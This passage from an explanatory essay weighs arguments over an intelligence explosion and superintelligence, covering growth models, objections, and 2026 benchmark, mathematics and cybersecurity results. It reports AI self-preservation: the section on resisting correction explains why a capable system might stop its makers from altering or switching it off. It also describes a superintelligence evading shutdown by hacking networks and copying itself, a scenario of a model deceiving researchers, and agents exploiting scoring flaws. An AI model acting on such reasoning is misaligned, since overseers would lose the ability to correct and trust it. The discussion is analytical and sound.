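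Suppose that r is 1.2 and that the first doubling takes a year. Since 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87, the second doubling takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. The infinite series of doubling times has a finite sum, 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, so mathematically, capability would pass every finite level within that time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. Capability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

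| Return on research (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

The early stages of the two paths look similar. Three doublings take about 2.6 years when r is 1.2 and about 3.5 years when r is 0.8, so with imperfect measurements it would be hard to tell which path AI was on until well into the process.

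Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite. The equation must stop describing the world by the date at which it gives infinite capability, but before then it could still describe a very large and rapid change.

### Estimates of the return on research

Historical data on AI progress give some idea of whether the return exceeds the threshold. Chan and colleagues define r slightly differently, as the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much faster progress goes when the research workforce grows and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, the exponent in the equation above becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Both versions of r therefore have a threshold of 1.

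They cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, all in the explosive range. Averaging across the areas, they get an exponent of about 1.39, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

There are good reasons to treat that date with caution. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The underlying study estimated the size of the workforce by counting people who had published papers. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may be due to more chips. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In Ord's account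 of the standard model, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues discuss several of these weaknesses themselves, along with some reasons the true return might be higher.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating AI progress as a single number. Under the usual equation, enough first-year computer science students could replace any brilliant researcher. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to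 cover more and more tasks.

Capability seems to pass, with an estimated return of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Efficiency barely passes, at 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations that drew on the full range of uncertainty, but that figure applies only to the model, which leaves out several possible obstacles. Tadepalli's more useful finding is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove nearly half of the uncertainty.

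Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, the loop is strong enough if each one-point rise makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. This threshold follows from estimates that past gains in algorithmic efficiency have been roughly proportional to research effort, and that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Using engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. It has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

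### What the equation leaves out

The equation has no term for computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a growing AI workforce can keep progress going if researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder. If they need both, because they eventually have to test ideas in large experiments, progress will stall however many AI researchers there are. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Tadepalli's 49 percent does not account for this possible obstacle.

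The equation also leaves out the time that experiments take. It describes improvement as continuous, but a real AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that however large the gains in each cycle, capability cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that larger gains in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

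Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get close to zero. In a plausible explosion, he thinks, growth would first speed up as machines took over from people and the cycles got shorter. Once the cycles could shrink no further, growth would become a fast but steady exponential, and it would finally level off near some ceiling. The ceiling might be a physical limit, or it might come much earlier, for instance from a lack of training data. The fast phase might still worry people living through it, even if growth never became infinite.

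It is also unclear what I, the variable for intelligence, measures. Chess ratings for computers have risen roughly in a straight line, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. A researcher can therefore find rising returns on one scale and falling returns on another for the same machines. Many models avoid this difficulty by measuring how efficiently AI uses computing power. Ord points out that these models then describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, which still has to be modelled.

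### Why a capable system might resist correction

The other main argument is about what a powerful AI would do. Its best-known sources are a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom's 2014 book. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in steps.

One argument for the warnings starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. The makers of an AI system may likewise give it a goal that differs from what they meant. The second step is that some things help with almost any goal. A system that is trying to cure a disease and one that is trying to make paperclips will both do better with more money, more computing power and better reasoning. Both will fail if someone switches them off or gives them a different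 goal. Bostrom calls such intermediate aims instrumental goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that very different systems would adopt the same ones.

If the makers notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system, it has a reason to stop them. If it is far more capable than they are, it will probably succeed. It does not need to hate people, be conscious or want to survive for its own sake.

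The argument shows only that resistance would be useful to such a system. To conclude that the system would resist, one must also assume that it pursues goals persistently, that its goals are open-ended enough to reward gathering more resources, and that deferring to people is not among its strongest goals. A program that only has to sort a list by noon, for example, gains nothing from taking over a power station. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about training on long, difficult tasks supports the assumption that the system would be persistent. Alignment researchers hope to make deferring to people one of a system's strongest goals.

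Some critics doubt that a superintelligent system would keep a foolish or murderous goal. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who did not believe that such a system would fail to care about human values. Defenders of the argument answer with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and values are independent, so a machine could understand that people don't want to die and still have no motive to spare them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon replied in 2022 that the argument relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". A system that is only good at reaching given goals may never question them, but it is unclear that it would also have the general intelligence needed to overpower humanity. A system with fully general intelligence might be able to reconsider its goals, though the new ones would not necessarily be better for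 people.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects from experience that present models tend to flatter their users, and so seem too deferential to people rather than not deferential enough. This is a fair description of many chatbots. But developers did not set out to make chatbots that flatter people, so the flattery is also a small example of training that produced something other than what they wanted.

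### The missing blueprint

Cal Newport's objection applies before any question about a superintelligent machine's goals arises. In September 2026, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to build such a machine, or even knows whether one is possible. He thinks making language models larger won't be nearly enough and that many key inventions are still missing. He regards recursive self-improvement as a way to avoid the question of how to build one, because it lets people say that AI will work out the details by itself.

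Newport's earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, compares discussions of superintelligence to a bioethics conference talk in which the speaker spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why anyone expected to clone one.

A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them thought it would take 15 years instead of five, it would be sensible to discuss fences. The researcher also argued that human brains prove general intelligence is possible, that companies will look for another method if language models are a dead end, and that twenty years is long enough to find one. These arguments are a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is not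 worth discussing. They do little to support warnings that give the end of the decade as a date, and the researcher did not intend them to.

Newport's complaint that nobody explains the mechanism has become less convincing, because Chan and colleagues describe the loop, name what could break it and list the data that would show whether it is working. One of Newport's own examples is also out of date. He wrote in the earlier essay that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, but AI agents have since converted programs of hundreds of thousands of lines.

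El Louadi made a similar argument in November 2025. He wrote that nobody had ever observed sustained self-improvement, and that people had devised every major advance in AI architecture. He also wrote that yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The falling gains prove little, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. His point about self-improvement is stronger, because companies have so far shown AI doing a growing share of research, but not sustaining its own improvement without growing human and financial input.

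A narrower version of Newport's objection still stands. Recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord thinks it is unclear whether current methods would be enough to master other kinds of task, even with unlimited computing power. Even a very rapid increase in the efficiency of AI research could therefore produce a system that is still worse than people at some things.

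### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI will be transformative but expect the change to take decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making useful products and spreading those products through the economy. The spread depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

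They apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that a company will not give an important job to an AI system that has failed at less important ones, so it would notice early if a system carried out orders too literally, the way Midas's wish was granted. They want to use monitoring, restricted access and emergency stops to limit the power people give AI systems, and they expect this to work without a complete solution to alignment.

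*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month, forecasts a very different future. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues describe a fictional American company that automates programming, uses the faster programming to automate AI research, and reaches superintelligence by around the end of 2027. Competition with China makes the company reluctant to stop when its researchers find signs that a model is deceiving them. In one ending the company carries on and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it slows down and humans keep control, though very few people hold that control.

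In this scenario, slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters, because the company that makes the AI is also its first user. It can use a new model for research on the day training finishes, whereas a hospital may need years to change how it works. Chan and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI research to be automated early: the work is almost entirely digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and the companies know their own work better than anyone else's.

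Both sides may be right about different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption, but it is little evidence of what happens inside AI companies.

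Late in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who wrote *AI 2027* agreed in a joint essay that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, which would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether such a system is near. *AI 2027* also has to show that a system which was superhuman at research inside one company could overcome the obstacles outside it, such as factories, supply chains and clinical trials, which will not speed up merely because research does.

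### Human frailty and checkpoints

Two popular objections hold that people can prevent the worst outcomes without studying superintelligence in detail. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed both from critics' articles and interviews, and tested them as philosophical arguments. The group is not neutral, since co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the call for a ban. But the group states its premises openly, so readers can judge them.

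The argument from human frailty is that AI can threaten humanity only when combined with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger. Society has good reasons to reduce them anyway, so it need not spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that better human conduct would prevent many serious harms, but they reject the conclusion. Somebody has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Some disasters may not need an identifiable failing, since several research groups could each act reasonably and still together produce something dangerous. If a defender counts that failure of coordination as a human failing, then every accident with any technology comes down to human frailty, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. People may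 also be unable to overcome their failings well enough or soon enough.

The checkpoints argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. People can decide not to build a superintelligence, connect it to weapons or automate the whole economy, and they can switch it off if it misbehaves. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version, which was not to build a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

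Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence is created are nearly useless. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build it, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and then cooperate, which the leading companies failed to do after the pause letter.

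Their reply to the later checkpoints skips a step. They infer from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that the machine could defeat each safeguard, but the definition doesn't establish how much money, access or hardware a real system would have on its first day. If capability grows gradually, people will meet weaker systems first and can learn from those systems' failures. The number of useful checkpoints therefore depends heavily on the growth model. The tenth doubling in the earlier example takes three and a half years with r at 0.8, which is enough time to pass a law, but less than four months with r at 1.2.

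People may also resist more than the scenarios allow. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts in which humanity gradually loses control, because they describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies, regulated them and sometimes redirected them. Jedlička does not find this wholly reassuring, since the conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive. But such resistance makes the checkpoints argument more plausible than it looks if one considers only the engineers and the machine. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for the means to use such a checkpoint.

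### Objections to the motives behind the warnings

James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that talk of superintelligence is a "strategy for power". In his account, company leaders warn of a catastrophe, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, and then ask for enormous investment and freedom from interference. He argues that claims that the technology is inevitable also help these leaders, because people who believe them stop asking whether anyone should build it.

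O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the formal power to restrain Altman, but Microsoft, the company's largest funder, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, many employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that commercial interests prevailed over the mission to protect humanity. He also notes that for decades people have predicted human-level AI within about 20 years, which is soon enough to attract money but too far off for them to be held accountable.

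This is a strong criticism of the companies, and much of it would hold even if superintelligence were a real danger, because a company can exaggerate a real risk for profit. O'Sullivan's evidence about motives therefore bears mainly on how far to trust what executives say, such as Altman's descriptions of OpenAI's intentions. It has almost no bearing on whether the arithmetic in a growth model is correct.

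The account also fits some speakers much better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies altogether, Coxon left Anthropic without any vested shares, and most signers of the call for a ban have nothing to sell. Swoboda and colleagues examine the related complaint that such warnings distract from present harms, and observe that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. O'Sullivan's examples of government policy also give the account mixed support. He objects that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strictest duties on the largest models, but those duties fell on the companies that he says benefit from the warnings. Those companies might still have benefited if the rules had kept smaller competitors out.

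Newport also criticises the companies' conduct but explains it differently. After talking to people connected with the companies, he came to believe that much of the recklessness comes from sincere futurист beliefs, held by people who take risks because they think humanity's future depends on their work. In his view, the OpenAI experiments that led to the July break-in were negligent, and the people responsible probably excused them as steps towards something much grander. O'Sullivan, by contrast, sees executives using the idea of superintelligence to make money. Both motives may exist in one company, but they call for different remedies, because removing the profit would do little to restrain a believer.

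O'Sullivan's proposals are closer to the *Statement on Superintelligence* than his criticism suggests. He wants citizens to have a say in whether companies pursue AGI at all, developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and countries to agree on limits for the most dangerous research.

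## What benchmarks and solved problems show about present ability

Much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about how capable AI already is. The growth models require a starting level, and Newport's doubts rest partly on things that models could not do when he wrote. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, but these tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. By then the best models solve nearly every task, so the scores no longer show which model is better. Evaluators have looked for measures that leave more room for improvement, and in 2026 AI has also solved problems that no one had been able to solve.

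### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a California non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. These professionals work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

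METR then gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, although the usual number is eight according to its March 2026 analysis. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and change the marks where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards near-certain failure on very long ones:

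success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and k that best fit the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted success rate is one half, whatever the value of k.

If a model has an h of 16 hours and a k of 0.87, setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives the task length at which it would succeed 80 percent of the time. Then (t/h)^k must be 0.25, so t is 16 × 0.25^(1/0.87), or about three and a quarter hours. Someone who needs four successes out of five would therefore have to keep to tasks that take a person less than half a working day, even though a 16-hour horizon equals two working days.

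### The readings for 2026

In three years the time horizon of the best models grew from a few minutes to about half a day.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
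| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the March analysis, where METR (2026) also explains a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth. The earlier rows predate the correction. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the interval for Opus 4.6 and quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

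The measured rate of growth depends on the starting year. METR's data give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The slowest rate means a little under fourfold growth in a year, and the fastest about seventeenfold.

METR cannot follow the trend much further with its present tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August it had added no other model.

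The trouble is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR has timed people on just five of the 31. When a model passes most of the long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on a handful of results and on the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the tasks that anyone can look up, mainly because the model had done so well on a few of them that involve machine-learning research. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

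The estimate also fell, to nine hours, when METR altered the data so that the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The better results lowered the estimate because the curve no longer had to flatten to account for a few failures on easy tasks. The same change almost doubled the 80 percent horizon. METR's data are reliable evidence of the broad rise over several years, but a gap of a few hours between two recent models means little.

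### What METR says the number does not mean

METR states a model's horizon in human hours, which describe how hard a task is. The most common of the misreadings METR has tried to correct is that a model with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

METR's human completion times also come from contractors who start with little background, because the tasks are self-contained. An employee who already knows a project would often need less time for the same work.

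A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours by METR's earlier estimate. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks, then, repeating the attempt does not help.

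The horizon applies mostly to software. A follow-up study in 2025 found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Both figures describe older models, and computer use has improved a great deal since, but a single horizon still cannot represent ability in general.

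METR also warns against converting the horizon into a share of jobs that AI can do. Most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. METR cannot measure horizons at 99 percent because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

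### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so harder tests can still measure progress after models reach the top of easier ones. Overlapping results let Epoch place old and new models on the same scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon matched Fable 5.2.

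Fable 5.2 scored above the trend Epoch had seen since late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI's contributions to research are speeding up progress, but note that this score is one data point.

A single overall score also leaves out differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Lee gives Astra's overall score as 166, three points below the figure in Epoch's November newsletter, so small gaps on this scale deserve little weight.

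*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Epoch tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose fourth tier is the hardest. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Later in the year, Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent in Epoch's own tests. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6 percent for that model. The best models now solve nearly all of these problems, so researchers can learn little from FrontierMath about which model is better at mathematics.

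OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured the same model with its own standard harness, the software around a model that controls things such as what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent, at a cost of $26,000. OpenAI used its own harness and changed two settings, which it said would better match real use.

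Both scores may be fair. A company that wants to know what the model can do in a good setup will prefer OpenAI's figure, while a researcher comparing models needs ARC Prize's standard conditions. The scores differ by 37 points, so a headline that gives either one without naming the harness is incomplete.

### The Riemann hypothesis

An unsolved problem avoids one weakness of benchmarks, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had. The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

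Alpöge released his work as 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Volunteers spent the next day checking the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their work. They first confirmed that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined the wording. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was the one in Mathlib and not some easier statement.

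The last check was on the logic itself, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. There are also mathematical proofs that two of these checkers never let an invalid argument through, provided that set theory itself is consistent. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs.

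Checking a proof is easier than understanding it. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, mathematicians will need months or years to extract the ideas, although Anthropic has already used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines.

The proof also shows what a mathematician and a model can do together, rather than what the model can do alone. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. According to the same report, most of the results that OpenAI released at once in October came from a single prompt. Those results are less famous, but they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help. *Quanta* counted 377 of them, while Williams counts 706 significant results.

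### Other problems solved in 2026

The first fairly well-known problem to be solved was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, whose solution OpenAI announced in May. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI put the whole result into Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

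In the same month, OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers, both reached with the help of GPT-6 Astra. The first concerns small gaps. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The second concerns unusually large gaps, where Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years.

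OpenAI's models also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the smallest possible mass of a particle in the theory, was still open in late November. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version in November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

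AI has produced too many results for its major proofs to be lucky hits. Williams notes that only six months separated the unit distance result from the Riemann proof, and OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October. AI's results also go beyond counterexamples, which a computer can search for. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, so no search for counterexamples could have settled it.

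In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Williams quotes Yudkowsky as calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof supports part of these warnings, because it shows that AI can contribute to the most advanced work in a hard science. It doesn't bear on the part about an AI's goals, since nothing in it suggests that Claude tried to acquire anything beyond the proof.

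### Computer security

Attackers usually break into computer systems through flaws in programs, and models have become good at finding and using such flaws. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. In expert-led assessments, the model could use previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in well-protected browsers. It also solved 88 percent of tasks on the first attempt in SRE-Bench, which requires a model to work out a program's logic without seeing the source code.

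GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. OpenAI worried that models might have seen old flaws during training, so it built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5 percent to 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may also have been harder, but drops this large are a good reason to be wary of perfect scores on old material.

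Epoch tried something closer to a real attack, on a test system with no internet connection. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to exploit the flaws. It broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. Epoch could not repeat this with Chrome. Coxon's warning that AI would soon be able to "hack anything" goes well beyond these results, but they already show a serious ability.

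### Physical tasks, computer screens and plain requests

Models perform less well on physical tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a two-minute time horizon for making coffee, compared with about two hours on METR's software tasks. The model dates from September 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what AI can do in a kitchen or a factory in December 2026.

AI systems have partial success with ordinary computer work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which requires a model to operate a desktop computer and gives partial credit. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, it scored 57.2 percent with the help of tools, compared with 65 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

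OpenAI published no human scores alongside these results, so they show room for improvement but not that people do better. No single person would do well on Humanity's Last Exam. Tests that imitate a job give clearer evidence that people still lead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of professional tax assignments, the best model passed 10.8 percent of attempts.

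Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reports, but Altman also conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

### Reliability over many steps

A model can be very good at each part of a job and still fail at the whole. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, one wrong step ruins the job, and mistakes are independent. Over 100 steps, its chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. To reach 90 percent, it would have to get each step right about 99.9 percent of the time, which means making only a tenth as many mistakes.

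The same reasoning can also be applied to the time horizon. If an agent had a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each hour of human work, and a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, its 80 percent horizon would be about five hours and its 99 percent horizon about 14 minutes. METR's logistic curve, with the illustrative k of 0.87, gives an 80 percent horizon of three and a quarter hours and a 99 percent horizon of about five minutes. The two curves have the same 50 percent horizon, but their 99 percent horizons, which would matter to a hospital or an airline, differ by almost a factor of three.

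Real mistakes are not independent. GPT-5 always failed some tasks and always passed others, which suggests that certain tasks contain a step it could not do at all. But an agent that notices a mistake can correct it, and then its chance of finishing the job is much higher than multiplying the chances of success at each step implies.

AI ability seems to be uneven at least partly because a computer can recognise a right answer more easily in some tasks than in others. This helps to explain why AI has done so well in mathematics. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so a model can keep trying until the step holds, and even a proof of 17 million lines can end up without an error. A tax return has no such checker, and its mistakes may stay hidden until the tax office finds them.

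### Why this is not superintelligence

Altman's 2025 claim that OpenAI had built systems "smarter than people in many ways" was vague, but it is now plainly true of parts of mathematics. In computer security, models can do work that used to need a skilled specialist, though no public test has shown them breaking into every system they try. Nobody has shown a machine that is more capable than people "in every field", as Wang described.

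Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Uneven ability matters because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, so brilliance in one cannot make up for failure in another. Epoch's index is an average, in which strong results can offset weak ones, so a very high score would not be enough to establish superintelligence. Good and Bostrom were writing about intellectual work, so clumsiness at physical tasks doesn't count against a model, but misunderstanding a plain request or failing routine professional assignments does.

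Google DeepMind's stricter definition requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years. Mathematicians had sought the Riemann proof for more than 160 years, but it doesn't show that a system meets this definition, because it solved a single problem and an expert guided the work for months.

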